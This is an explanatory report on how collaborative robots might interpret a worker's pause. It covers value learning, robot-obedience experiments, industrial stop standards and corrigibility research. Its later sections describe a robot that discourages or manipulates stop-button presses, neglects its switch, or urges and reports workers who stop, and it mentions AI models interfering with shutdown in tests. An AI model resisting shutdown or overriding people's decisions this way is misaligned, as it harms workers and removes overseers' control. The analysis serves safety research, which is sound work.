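# When a worker stops: whether a collaborative robot should override or reinterpret the decision, and how robots should model irrational human behaviour

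## What goes wrong when a robot treats a pause as a mistake?

A collaborative robot, or cobot, works close to people in a shared space, usually without a fence. Factories use cobots to hold, lift, fetch and fasten while a person does the parts of the job that need dexterity or judgement. Researchers would also like cobots to learn what the people beside them want and help them get it. Such a robot has to interpret everything its partner does, including stopping. It can override the stop by treating it as a mistake and either acting against it or pressing the person to undo it. Or it can reinterpret the stop by revising its estimate of what the person wants or knows.

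Suppose a worker and a cobot are assembling gearboxes. The cobot holds each housing steady and passes parts to the worker, who seats the gears and drives the screws. With twelve units left in the batch, the worker puts down the driver, steps back from the bench and says nothing.

The pause could mean at least four things. The worker may be in pain, or too tired to go on safely. The worker may have noticed a fault that the robot's sensors do not detect, such as a burr in the last housing or a smell of hot oil. The worker may have decided to rest and leave the batch until the next morning, and would decide the same way on any other day. Or the pause may be a lapse on a slack afternoon, which the worker will regret at five o'clock with twelve housings still in their trays.

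These four pauses look much the same on the robot's camera, but they call for quite different responses. Pressing for more work risks an injury if the worker is in pain, and twelve bad gearboxes if there is a fault. If the worker wants to rest, pressing takes away some of their say over the afternoon. Only a lapse gives the robot any reason to press the worker, and missing a lapse results in a late batch. Because a late batch is much less serious than an injury, a robot would need rather good evidence of a lapse before acting on one.

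People who work together make allowances for each other all day. One gets tired, another disagrees about the method, another's enthusiasm comes and goes, and the others understand because they have the same ups and downs. A cobot has nothing like willingness that could fluctuate, so it places the last housing exactly as it placed the first. The person is therefore the main source of variation in a record of the joint work, and a designer can easily treat that variation as error.

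### From "wants the batch finished" to "carry on"

The problem starts earlier in the afternoon, while the work is going well. As the robot watches the worker finish one gearbox after another, it estimates the worker's reward function, a numerical description of how good each outcome or action is for them. Inferring a person's reward function from what they do or say is called value learning. One standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it.

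A robot should not simply adopt a person's desires as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who makes coffee every morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee without starting to want coffee itself. The paper therefore describes the problem as a two-player game, now called an assistance game, in which both players receive the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward function at the start. The robot assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and updates those probabilities as it watches the person.

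People do not always choose what is best for them, so these models also need a rule for errors. The usual rule is that people are noisily rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, and their errors are rarer the more they cost. In symbols:

P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action / β)

The noise parameter β sets how random the person's choices are. At 0 the person always picks the best option, and as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off, uses this convention. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies by β instead of dividing, so a high β there means a more rational person.

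For example, suppose the robot has settled on a reward function in which carrying on is worth 12 to the worker, one for each remaining gearbox, and stopping is worth 0. Suppose also that β is 4. The worker then stops, although the model gave stopping a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 5 per cent.

If the robot is certain of its reward function, it can only conclude that the worker has just made one of the errors that the model predicts about one time in twenty. It does not change its estimate of what the worker wants, because it considers no alternative. The robot's job is to raise the worker's reward, and the worker is apparently about to forgo 12 units of it, so a robot working correctly will count urging the worker to continue as help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that a robot sure of what a person wants has reason to prevent whatever it takes to be that person's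 mistake.

Now give the robot one more candidate. Let it start with a 5 per cent probability that the worker is in pain and that carrying on is worth −12. On that hypothesis a stop is about 95 per cent likely. After a single pause, Bayes' rule raises the probability of pain from 5 to about 51 per cent, the expected value of carrying on drops just below zero, and the case for urging disappears. But raise β to 24, so that the robot takes the worker to be very erratic, and the same pause lifts the probability of pain only to about 8 per cent. The robot urges the worker on after all. Its reading of the pause depends heavily on two choices that a designer made before the shift began, namely which explanations to include and how error-prone to assume people are. (Noise of this kind also has no direction, unlike procrastination, say, which needs a model of its own.)

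The other explanations are easy to leave out. *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people put together a six-step practice assembly, which took them just under four minutes on average. The researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to the order in which each person worked, to estimate how much that person liked to stay with the same part or tool and whether they left the strenuous or fiddly steps until late. They then used those estimates to predict the order in which the same person would build a model aeroplane, which took seventeen steps.

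Effort is prominent in this model, but it affects only the order of the steps. The model includes only the actions needed to complete the assembly, so it cannot represent a participant who stops and puts down the screwdriver at step nine. This simplification is sensible for predicting the next step of a nine-minute task, but it would be a poor basis for judging a pause in an eight-hour shift.

This simplification is tempting in factories because the job defines the goal. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) sort assisting robots by what each has to work out. A reactive robot is given both the person's goal and the way the person will pursue it. A collaborative robot is given the goal but must learn how its partner likes to work. An unprompted robot is given neither. They argue that exact knowledge of the goal is realistic only in industrial settings with concrete, repetitive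 tasks such as multi-step assembly. The gearbox bench is one such setting.

However, a robot can know a worker's goal without knowing how much that goal matters to the worker at that moment. In Patel and Chernova's own formalism, the value of a goal depends on a hidden state that includes fatigue, and the robot cannot access this state. Fatigue can also make each action harder. Finishing the batch may be the right goal at two o'clock and the wrong one at four, even though nothing the robot can observe has changed.

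The assistance game, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first defined it, has a related gap. The parameters of the person's reward stay fixed for the whole game, and both players see the state of the world. Tiredness that builds up over the afternoon, and that only the worker feels, doesn't fit naturally into this definition. A designer can extend the model to include it, but has to think of doing so.

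### Stop commands and withdrawals

So far, this report has used "stop" for two different events. A stop command is a person's instruction or button press that stops the robot. In a withdrawal, a person pauses or leaves the work, with or without giving the robot a command. The gearbox worker's stop is a withdrawal. The difference matters because the two events are evidence about different things.

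A stop command is easier to interpret. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between letting the robot finish its planned movement and switching it off, which keeps it where it is for the rest of the time. When someone switches the robot off, it can therefore infer that the person preferred it to stand still rather than continue, and it can lower its estimate of the planned movement's value.

A withdrawal comes with no such pair of options. By stepping back, the worker might have turned down another gearbox, a slower pace, or a word with the supervisor. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set of options stays implicit, the robot may guess it wrongly and then infer the wrong reward.

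They also suggest that the choice of signal is informative, because a person who switches the robot off has decided against correcting it or talking to it. By the same reasoning, a worker who steps back without touching the button has decided against stopping the robot. But this inference is of limited use, because it doesn't explain why the worker left the button alone. The robot's movements may have been fine, the worker's hand may have hurt too much to reach for anything, or the worker may never have thought that a robot needed to be told.

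A robot can obey every stop command and still badger a worker who steps back, because stepping back is not a command. The stop functions that safety rules require cover the robot's motion, but not what it may say to a person who has stopped working.

### What the robot could do next

When the worker steps back, the robot has at least eight possible responses. In rising order of pressure on the worker, they are:

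1. Stop. The arm halts and stays halted until someone restarts it.
2. Wait. The arm holds still, ready to resume when the worker returns.
3. Slow down. The robot continues with its own part of the job at a lower pace.
4. Ask. "Do you want to stop here?"
5. Remind. "There are twelve units left."
6. Urge. "Please carry on, you are nearly done."
7. Report to a supervisor. The robot passes word of the pause to someone with power over the worker.
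8. Carry on regardless. The robot keeps presenting housings as if the worker had never stepped back.

The order is rough, because a reminder can be a courtesy to a worker who has lost count, and a question repeated every thirty seconds amounts to urging. An injured worker may need a report, but reports rank near the top because their consequences come from the employer and the worker may not know about them. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, cites survey data that associate cobots with more intense work, less autonomy and more surveillance. The data don't establish that cobots are the cause, but they are a reason not to treat a report as neutral.

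A robot can stop, wait or ask without first deciding why the worker stopped. These responses suit what this report calls flexible interpretation, which means keeping open several explanations of a person's behaviour and the possibility that all of them are wrong. Urging the worker to continue makes sense only if the robot has more or less ruled out pain, a fault and a settled wish to rest. Both urging and carrying on regardless are plain cases of override.

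### What factory cobots can infer in 2026

Most cobots at work today react to sensors and don't infer what anybody wants. According to EU-OSHA, a robot may slow or stop when a laser scanner or depth camera shows that the operator is close, or when a sensor on its arm detects contact. In one common arrangement, the monitored standstill, the robot halts when a person enters the shared space and can resume its task as soon as the person leaves. A gearbox worker who stepped back out of the space would set the robot moving again because its sensors detected a clear space, not because it had judged the pause to be a mistake.

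Most cobots do not collaborate very closely either. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, finds that a large share of them work beside people on separate tasks, or take turns with them. IFR's *How robots work alongside humans* puts cobots at 10.5 per cent of the 541,302 industrial robots that factories installed in 2023, or about 57,000 machines. In a 2024 European survey that EU-OSHA cites, 10 per cent of respondents in industry reported cobots at their workplace. Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, reports that the revised safety standards use the term "collaborative application" and no longer label the machine itself a cobot.

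Machine learning is slowly arriving in cobots. EU-OSHA notes that some now include it, along with computer vision, while the IFR says manufacturers are still developing cobots that learn. IFR's *AI in Robotics* predicts wide adoption of AI across robotics over the next five to ten years, but the IFR represents robot makers, so its forecast warrants some caution.

In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) grouped recorded sequences of human actions into types of partner, learned a reward function for each type, and had a small industrial robot adapt to its partner's apparent type. Any system of this design would have trouble with a new partner whose reasons for stopping matched none of the types.

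General-purpose robots would have to infer more of what people mean. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that take a task in ordinary language and carry it out using cameras, touch and other sensors. Such instructions leave a lot unsaid. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, and a worker who says "let's finish the batch" does not add "unless my wrist starts to hurt". A robot following ordinary language has to fill in these conditions, so it also has to form some view of what people mean when they stop.

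Sinha and colleagues also observe that developers mostly collect expert demonstrations that end in success. If so, a robot trained on them will have few examples of people stopping for a good reason. They also point out that models that produce text could generate questions when they are uncertain. That would make it realistic for a robot at the gearbox bench to ask the worker about a pause, but also to urge the worker fluently to continue.

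This work is still some way from use in factories. Sinha and colleagues deliberately discuss notional systems. Patel and Chernova tested their unprompted robot with a language model in the role of the user, because long studies with real people are costly and risky. The gearbox cobot is thus a composite of capabilities at different stages of development. Factories already use the sensors, robots can infer preferences in short laboratory tasks, and current language models could readily produce the speech. A robot that combines these on a working production line and then decides that the worker should not have stopped is still hypothetical.

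## Do people carry on when a robot presses them?

A robot that urges a tired worker to continue does little harm if the worker ignores it and stops. Researchers have been testing since the early 2010s whether people ignore such urging, usually by giving volunteers a boring task and having a robot object when they try to leave. In the experiments that used this method most directly, roughly half of the volunteers stayed to the end.

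### Renaming files for a robot called Jim

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, adapted psychologist Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience studies, in which an experimenter pressed volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. The University of Manitoba team replaced the shocks with the tedious task of changing image file extensions from .jpg to .png by hand, supposedly to produce examples for a machine-learning system. The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500 and beyond, and nobody told the participants how many batches there would be.

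Two members of the team, James Young and Derek Cormier, describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Half the participants had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The other half had a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a child-like voice, named Jim. The team introduced the robot as an advanced artificial intelligence, but a hidden operator in the next room controlled what it said and did, as IEEE Spectrum reports. The team told participants twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they felt they had given enough data.

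When a participant tried to leave, the experimenter said, "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant insisted, the experimenter said that there was not enough data yet, then that it was essential to go on, and finally that "the experiment requires that you continue." The sequence restarted if the participant tried to leave again. A session ended after 80 minutes or five objections.

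With the robot in charge, 46 per cent of participants renamed files for the full 80 minutes, compared with 86 per cent with the human in charge. Participants seemed reluctant to obey the robot. They argued with it, tried to reason with it and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had carried on even though they thought it might be broken.

These percentages are uncertain because the groups were small. They match 6 people out of 13 and 12 out of 14, and for the group of 13 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 71 per cent. The experiment also had no group that worked beside a silent robot, and some people who say they have had enough will return to the task unprompted, out of politeness or because they have nothing better to do. So the comparison shows that a human kept people at the task longer than a Nao did, but not how much the robot's prods added.

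The same laboratory then varied the robot in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, 2015). The team compared an apparently autonomous robot with a remote-controlled one. They also compared the Nao with two machines that look nothing like a person, a disc-shaped Roomba and a computer server with lights and sounds. Of 32 participants, 44 per cent kept going to the end. The team found no effect of either body or apparent autonomy on obedience, and suggested that how much authority people took the robot to have mattered more.

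*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reached the same conclusion over a longer series of experiments. The rates were 46 per cent for the Nao, 38 per cent for the disc and 50 per cent for the server. With so few people per machine, only a very large difference would have stood out, so this is weak evidence that the body makes no difference. The rates for the human and the Nao are exactly those of 2013, which suggests that the later paper extends the first set of data rather than replicating the result independently.

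### Ten seconds without typing

In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) independently repeated the experiment in Poland, using the same file-renaming task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. Obedience was 63 per cent under the robot and 75 per cent under a human, a much narrower gap than in Manitoba but in the same direction.

The most relevant detail for a cobot is what triggered the prods. According to SWPS University, where the team works, the robot or human experimenter prodded participants when they showed signs of reluctance, such as pausing for more than ten seconds. That rule treats every withdrawal as something to correct, whatever the reason, and would be very easy to program into a cobot.

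People also worked more slowly for the robot. They renamed 224 files on average, against 355 under the human, and took an average of 82 seconds per file, against 23. These averages don't fit together, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take five hours. A few very slow participants may have raised the average time, so the file count is the safer comparison. A robot can evidently keep people at a task without getting much work out of them. The robot's manner may also matter. The World Economic Forum's *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (2018) describes a study in which people did better on a cognitive test under a "mean" robot than under a "nice" one, but the study didn't compare a robot with a person.

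The two experiments in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) gave the robot a lesser role, as a coach under a human experimenter. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images and could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The robot answered the first four requests with increasingly firm advice to keep practising, however well the participant was doing. The fifth request ended the session.

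The analysis covered 60 civilians in the first experiment and 91 cadets at the United States Air Force Academy in the second. In both, people practised for about nine minutes before first asking to move on. After a robot prodded them to continue, they practised for another eight to eleven minutes on average, compared with 22 to 28 minutes after a human coach did. Although the cadets were trained to follow orders, they practised about as long after the robots' prods as the civilians did. Size did not help either, as Baxter, a two-armed factory robot about six feet tall, got the shortest extension, at just under eight minutes, though the differences between the robots were not statistically significant.

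Unlike the Polish volunteers, these participants kept up their standards, and their accuracy was the same under every coach. But they wanted to move on to a test, not go home, and more practice could plausibly help them pass it. This study also had no group without a coach, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Two other experiments show how much the setting matters. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) again used supposed electric shocks, with a robot instructing 20 people and a professor instructing another 20. About 90 per cent obeyed in both groups. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams posted a robot as a guard at the exit of a building, and about 60 per cent of people followed its instructions. However, a detour to another door takes very little effort, so this result is weak evidence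 of whether people would work for eighty more minutes because a robot told them to.

### Friendly robots can press harder

A University of Toronto study, however, suggests that a robot can persuade people without authority. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat had a Pepper robot help 32 volunteers with memory tasks and puzzles. Each volunteer gave an answer, heard the robot's suggestion and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper acted as the experimenter, with no other person in the room. For the others, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper.

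The helper was more persuasive. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that it persuaded around 60 per cent of both men and women. The robot in charge persuaded about 25 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women, but with only 16 people in the authority group, that difference could easily be chance. To explain the helper's advantage, Saunderson suggests, in the University of Toronto's summary, that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority or may feel threatened by one that acts like a boss.

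The Toronto result doesn't contradict the Manitoba one, because changing a puzzle answer on a robot's advice is very different from staying at a task one has asked to leave. It does suggest that a cobot that never gives orders can still exert considerable pressure. "You are nearly done" from a friendly helper may work better than a command. In an earlier study, Saunderson also found that emotional appeals, such as a robot saying it would be sad if people didn't help, worked better than rational ones, even though participants knew the robot had no such feelings.

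### From volunteers to workers

The people in these experiments weren't doing their own paid jobs. The survey data that EU-OSHA cites come from workplaces, but they don't isolate the effect of a robot's requests. Any estimate for the gearbox bench therefore has to be based on laboratory results, with adjustments.

The biggest adjustment is for what people could lose by refusing. The Manitoba volunteers could leave without penalty, and the team had told them so three times. A worker who ignores a cobot may lose a bonus or a supervisor's goodwill, especially if the robot reports pauses, so pressure at work should be stronger. *A Matter of Height* (2025), a study of whether taller robots get more compliance, counts people as complying only if they "also had the option to refuse." A worker who fears losing the job has that option only formally, and an obedience rate cannot show whether anyone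 has the authority to press such a worker at all.

The robot's role, by contrast, probably makes a cobot easier to refuse than Jim. Jim ran the experiment, whereas a cobot hands over gearbox housings, and a worker has no particular reason to think it is in charge. Yet Cormier and colleagues suspected that some participants had shifted the authority from the robot to a person, in which case they were obeying the researchers behind Jim. A factory worker may likewise hear a cobot's "please carry on" as the employer's wish. I therefore expect a cobot to have less authority than Jim only where workers know that its requests don't come from management.

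Renaming files is also a harmless task that at worst bores people, and someone with a sharp pain in the wrist would presumably resist more firmly. The pressure would then be weaker when giving in does the most damage. The Polish shock experiment is a reason not to rely on this, although the harm there was supposedly to somebody else, and people may have doubted that it was real.

Familiarity with a robot could make workers more or less likely to do what it asks. The volunteers met their robot once, for about an hour. After two hundred shifts, a worker knows which of its requests are safe to ignore and whether the supervisor has ever complained about ignored requests. People don't always resent direction from a robot. MIT News describes a study in which people working in pairs with a robot preferred to give it more control over who did what, though dividing up tasks is different from objecting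 when someone stops.

Small samples make the estimate less certain but don't bias it in either direction. A designer should assume that urging will get some workers to carry on when they have good reason to stop, but should not treat 46 per cent, or any other figure from these experiments, as a forecast for a factory.

### How giving in becomes evidence

Compliance also misleads the robot. The robot that assumed the gearbox worker was very erratic raised its estimate of the probability that the worker was in pain only from 5 to 8 per cent after the pause, so it urged the worker on. Suppose the worker then sighs and picks up the driver again.

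If the robot's model leaves out the effect of its own urging, the robot will treat the worker's response as a new, free choice between carrying on and stopping. Under the noisily rational rule, choosing to carry on lowers the odds of pain by the same factor that the pause raised them. The robot's estimate of the probability of pain therefore returns to 5 per cent, as if the worker had never paused.

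The error is in the probabilities that the robot feeds into Bayes' rule. It should be using these:

P(pain | resumes after urging) ∝ P(resumes | pain, urging) × P(pain | pause)

Instead, it has used the probability that a person in pain would carry on if nobody pressed them. If half of all workers give in to urging, whatever their reason for stopping, then resuming is no evidence about pain and the estimate should stay at 8 per cent. Resuming is informative only to the extent that people with good reasons to stop hold out more often than people without them. They probably do, but these experiments didn't measure how much more often. In the radar study, the coach gave everyone the same advice to continue and acknowledged in its last two prods that the participant's performance was already good enough, so participants' continued practice was no evidence that they had been wrong to ask to move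 on.

The error grows if the robot learns from many pauses. Suppose it sees 40 pauses, 10 of them lapses and 30 made for a good reason, and urges the worker to resume each time. If half of the workers in each group give in, the robot sees 20 resumptions, 15 of which follow pauses made for a good reason. If it counts all 20 as confirmed mistakes, it will estimate that half of all pauses are lapses, when the true share is a quarter.

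In this example, the robot's estimate of how often workers are mistaken measures how persuasive the robot is. With a friendlier manner, it will get more people to give in, so it will count more stops as mistakes even though the workers haven't changed. It will then have more reason to press the next person who pauses, and perhaps to raise β, since workers who seem to keep stopping by mistake look erratic.

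The quality of people's work won't reliably show whether they are reluctant. The Polish volunteers slowed down under the robot, which a designer could treat as a sign of reluctance, but the radar participants were no less accurate. A robot with a ten-second rule might count slower work as further lapses and urge people more often.

Workers' answers may be unreliable if they are asked afterwards. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) note that researchers often use compliance as a measure of trust, and that participants typically agree, when asked, that they complied because they trusted the system. A worker who gave in may agree just as readily that the robot was right, particularly if a supervisor can read the answer. Asking a neutral question before the robot urges the worker to carry on would avoid some of this bias.

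At the least, the robot should record what it said before a worker resumed, and separate those cases from the ones in which the worker resumed unprompted. It could also stay silent after some pauses, chosen at random. Comparing how often people resume with and without urging would show the effect of the urging, which the Manitoba experiment could not show because it had no silent robot. The comparison would not show whether the workers who resumed under pressure should have done so.

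## Is it enough that the worker can switch the robot off?

An obvious remedy for a cobot that pressures people who pause is to let them switch it off. EU-OSHA says every collaborative workplace must have an emergency stop, and that the operator must be able to halt the robot with a single action. This protects the gearbox worker from a moving arm, however the robot has classified the pause. It gives much less protection from speech, pace targets and reports, because none of these requires the arm to move.

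### How a cobot stops

The main international requirements for stopping a robot are in ISO 10218, a two-part standard from the International Organization for Standardization. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, and *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete installation around it. The 2025 editions absorbed most of an earlier specification on collaborative work. Five functions matter most at the gearbox bench.

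| Function | What triggers it | What the arm does | How it starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses the button | Halts as quickly as it safely can | Someone releases the button, then restarts the robot |
| Protective stop | A sensor or guard detects that a safety limit no longer holds | Halts | After a reset, or automatically where that is safe |
| Monitored standstill | A person enters the shared space | Stays still with its power on while the controller checks for movement | Automatically, once the person leaves |
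| Speed and separation monitoring | A person comes too close | Slows down or steers around the person, and halts if the gap is still too small | Automatically, once the gap is wide enough |
| Power and force limiting | The arm touches someone | Keeps the force below a set limit, halts and may back away | Depends on the risk assessment |

Of these five, only the emergency stop begins with a person's decision. The standard also provides for a normal stop, which ends ordinary work. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, one purpose of the normal stop is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

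The other functions respond to physical measurements. In speed and separation monitoring, for example, the controller has to keep enough distance for the arm to stop before a person can reach it. In simplified form:

safe distance = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + m

In this formula, v_h is the speed at which the person might approach, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is its reaction time, t_s is its braking time, d_s is its braking distance, and m is a margin for measurement error. None of these terms depends on why the person moves. Suppose a person could approach at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves at 0.5. If the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3, with a 10-centimetre margin, the safe distance is about 87 centimetres. Halving the robot's speed and braking time reduces it to about 54, so a slower robot can work closer to people.

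### Why the robot's judgement cannot block a stop

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply to machines sold in Europe from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. Under the regulation, once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Stop controls take priority over start controls, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

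These rules don't prescribe a particular computer architecture, but the usual way to meet them is to keep the safety functions apart from the software that plans the task. The planner decides where the arm should go next. A separate safety controller reads the buttons and safety sensors and decides whether the arm may move at all. The arm moves only if both agree:

motion = planner requests it AND safety controller permits it

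Once the worker presses the button, the permission is gone and the planner's request has no effect. The planner may model the worker as very erratic, with a noise parameter of 24, and assign a probability close to 1 to the press being a mistake. The safety controller receives none of these estimates, so they cannot delay the stop. The planner can also stop the robot itself, for instance because the worker looks tired, but it cannot cancel a stop.

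Reliability is another reason for the separation. Engineers grade safety functions by performance level, which reflects how unlikely a function is to fail dangerously. At level d, the second highest of five, the probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. A simple circuit with two independent channels can meet this target, and an engineer can check the calculation. Nobody can offer a comparable figure for software that guesses whether a worker is in pain or slacking.

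The separation isn't absolute, because the European Union's regulation allows manufacturers to use machine learning in safety functions, such as recognising a person in a camera image, though these systems need a special assessment procedure. In July 2026 the European Union also moved most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements for machinery into the machinery rules, to be added through further legislation that must apply by 2 August 2028. A vision system that detects people may therefore use machine learning, but detecting a person is a much narrower task than deciding whether that person was right to stop.

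Some lawyers would give the robot a larger role. In *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots*, Vecellio Segate and Daly (2023) propose that smart cobots should enforce safety rules on themselves and on the people around them. They argue that human supervisors react slowly and sometimes interrupt work out of excessive caution. Their case relies partly on future quantum computers, which they concede would not make the robot's decisions easier to explain. They also warn that a robot may treat a person's correction as noise or misread a person's pain. Their points support letting a smart cobot add precautions, but not letting it overrule a stop.

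### The switch at the gearbox bench

Suppose the worker steps back, hears "Please carry on, you are nearly done" and presses the stop button. The arm halts at once, but the loudspeaker may keep playing reminders, because European Union rules tie the stop control at each workstation to the hazards there, and engineers would not ordinarily class a spoken reminder as a hazard. The pace target is probably stored in the factory's production system, which keeps timing the work. The stop may even trigger a message to a supervisor.

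The regulation addresses pace through design requirements. Manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and psychological stress as far as possible, taking into account principles including "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". This could help the gearbox worker a good deal if the manufacturer takes it seriously. But the worker cannot enforce it by pressing a button, and an employer can set a punishing pace even on a well-designed machine.

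Pressing the button may also have drawbacks for the worker. Someone has to release it and restart the robot, which takes time and attracts attention. A worker who presses it to rest may seem to be misusing emergency equipment, particularly if the normal stop is out of reach. The regulation requires some records of safety-related decisions and interventions, and limits their purpose to showing the authorities that the machine complies. That limit doesn't prevent a production system from keeping its own count of stoppages, which a manager could use to compare workers.

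These costs affect what a robot can infer from an untouched button. Suppose that halting the robot is worth 6 to a worker in pain, and that the noise parameter is 4. A noisily rational worker would press the button about 82 per cent of the time. If pressing it costs the worker 8 in lost bonus and goodwill, the chance of a press falls to about 38 per cent. A robot whose model omits the cost will take an untouched button as fairly strong evidence that the worker is not in pain, even though most workers in pain would not press it.

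The switch is also a crude way to decline the robot's advice. The worker may want the cobot to keep holding the housing steady while they rest a sore hand for a few minutes, or to continue at half the pace without comment. Pressing the button stops the prompts, if the loudspeaker is connected to it, but also stops the help. A worker who needs that help most, perhaps because of an injury, loses the most by pressing the button. A separate control that silenced the robot's prompts and suspended its pace target would be more useful.

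A worker can walk away without pressing a stop button, and a robot that uses speed and separation monitoring is allowed to move faster as the worker gets farther away. But a hand-guided robot's arm moves only while the operator holds a control, so an operator who lets go and leaves automatically stops at least the arm. Having a switch doesn't settle whether the worker is entitled to leave, which is a question of employment law.

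After the restart, the robot may treat the gearbox worker exactly as it did before. Under the rules for emergency stops, releasing the button must not set the machine moving, and someone must start it deliberately. The rules do not require anyone to change the planner's estimate of what the worker wants. If the software logs the stop as an interruption and reloads its previous state, it will still assign the remaining gearboxes a value of 12 and will urge the worker to continue at the next pause. The worker would have to keep stopping the robot, and bear the burden each time.

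Finally, a sudden stop can itself be dangerous. Suppose the worker and the cobot are lifting a gearbox into a crate. If the arm stops suddenly while the worker is still moving, the load may wrench the worker's wrist. If the gripper opens, the worker suddenly has to hold the whole weight. The European Union's regulation therefore requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and forbids machines from dropping what they are holding. When someone isolates the machine from its power supply, circuits that hold parts in place may stay live if there are special precautions.

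Engineers can stop a robot by cutting the power to its motors immediately, by braking and then cutting the power, or by braking with the power left on. An emergency stop uses one of the first two methods, and monitored standstill uses the third. EU-OSHA notes that if the arm has trapped a hand, the robot may need to reverse instead of holding still so that the person can get free. Designers have to work out in advance how to stop each task safely, based on loads, speeds and whether a hand could be trapped. A robot may take half a second longer to stop because it is carrying something heavy, but it should not take longer because its software calculates that the worker is making a mistake.

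### Would a learning robot try to avoid the switch?

A separate safety controller prevents the planner from blocking a stop command, but not from influencing whether the worker gives one. Suppose the planner scores 12 for a finished batch and 0 for a stopped one. Anything that makes the worker less likely to press the stop button then raises the planner's expected score. The planner could have the robot distract the worker with a question, or hold a housing where it makes the button awkward to reach. A goal that a stop would interrupt is enough to create this incentive, even if the planner has no separate goal of staying on. In tests in 2025 and 2026, most AI models let a shutdown go ahead in most runs, but some models interfered in some runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

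Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined a possible remedy called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, had proposed earlier. Its aim is to make the robot care equally about the outcomes with and without a press. The robot has one utility function for normal work, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down properly, U_S. The designer then adds a compensating amount, θ, whenever someone presses the button:

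- without a press, the robot scores U_N
- with a press, it scores U_S + θ
- θ = expected U_N without a press − expected U_S with a press

If the robot expects 12 from finishing the batch and 0 from shutting down, θ is 12. The robot then expects 12 whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to prevent a press or cause one. More generally, the robot's expected score equals its expected U_N without a press, however likely a press is.

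The same indifference causes the method's failures, because an indifferent robot has no reason to keep the switch working. If the button's cable is fraying and a repair would take a minute, the robot does better to spend that minute on gearboxes. If it writes a program or sets up another machine to do part of the job, it also has no reason to give the new system a switch. Soares and colleagues recognised this problem and concluded that no proposal they had examined met all their requirements. The consequences are milder on a factory cobot, because people maintain the safety circuit.

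The robot also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it can rest each housing on a support, or save a few seconds by swinging it through the air. If a stop is likely, using the support is safer. But θ makes the robot neutral about being stopped by offsetting any loss a stop would cause. The planner therefore chooses the faster movement, which can leave the robot badly prepared for a stop.

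A less obvious failure is that the robot may gain by influencing when people press the button. Suppose a batch is equally likely to be sound, and worth 12, or faulty, and worth 0. If presses are unrelated to faults, the robot's expected score is 6. If it can get the worker to press whenever the batch is faulty, every batch without a press is sound, and its expected score rises to 12, although it has produced no more good gearboxes. The designer could remove this incentive by setting θ separately for each batch, at what that batch would have been worth without the press. The robot would still neglect the switch and plan as if no stop were coming.

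A more basic problem for the gearbox worker is that utility indifference, even if it works perfectly, applies only to the button. If the worker steps back without pressing it, the robot is still scored by U_N and can raise that score by persuading the worker to finish the batch. A designer could extend the method to cover withdrawals, but the robot would first have to recognise them, and a worker who is withdrawing looks much like one who is going to fetch a screwdriver.

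### Should the robot learn from being stopped?

A robot can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong, gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and brings it indoors, and the robot loses the reward it would have earned. After enough rainy days, it learns to stay inside, even though carrying boxes is the more important job.

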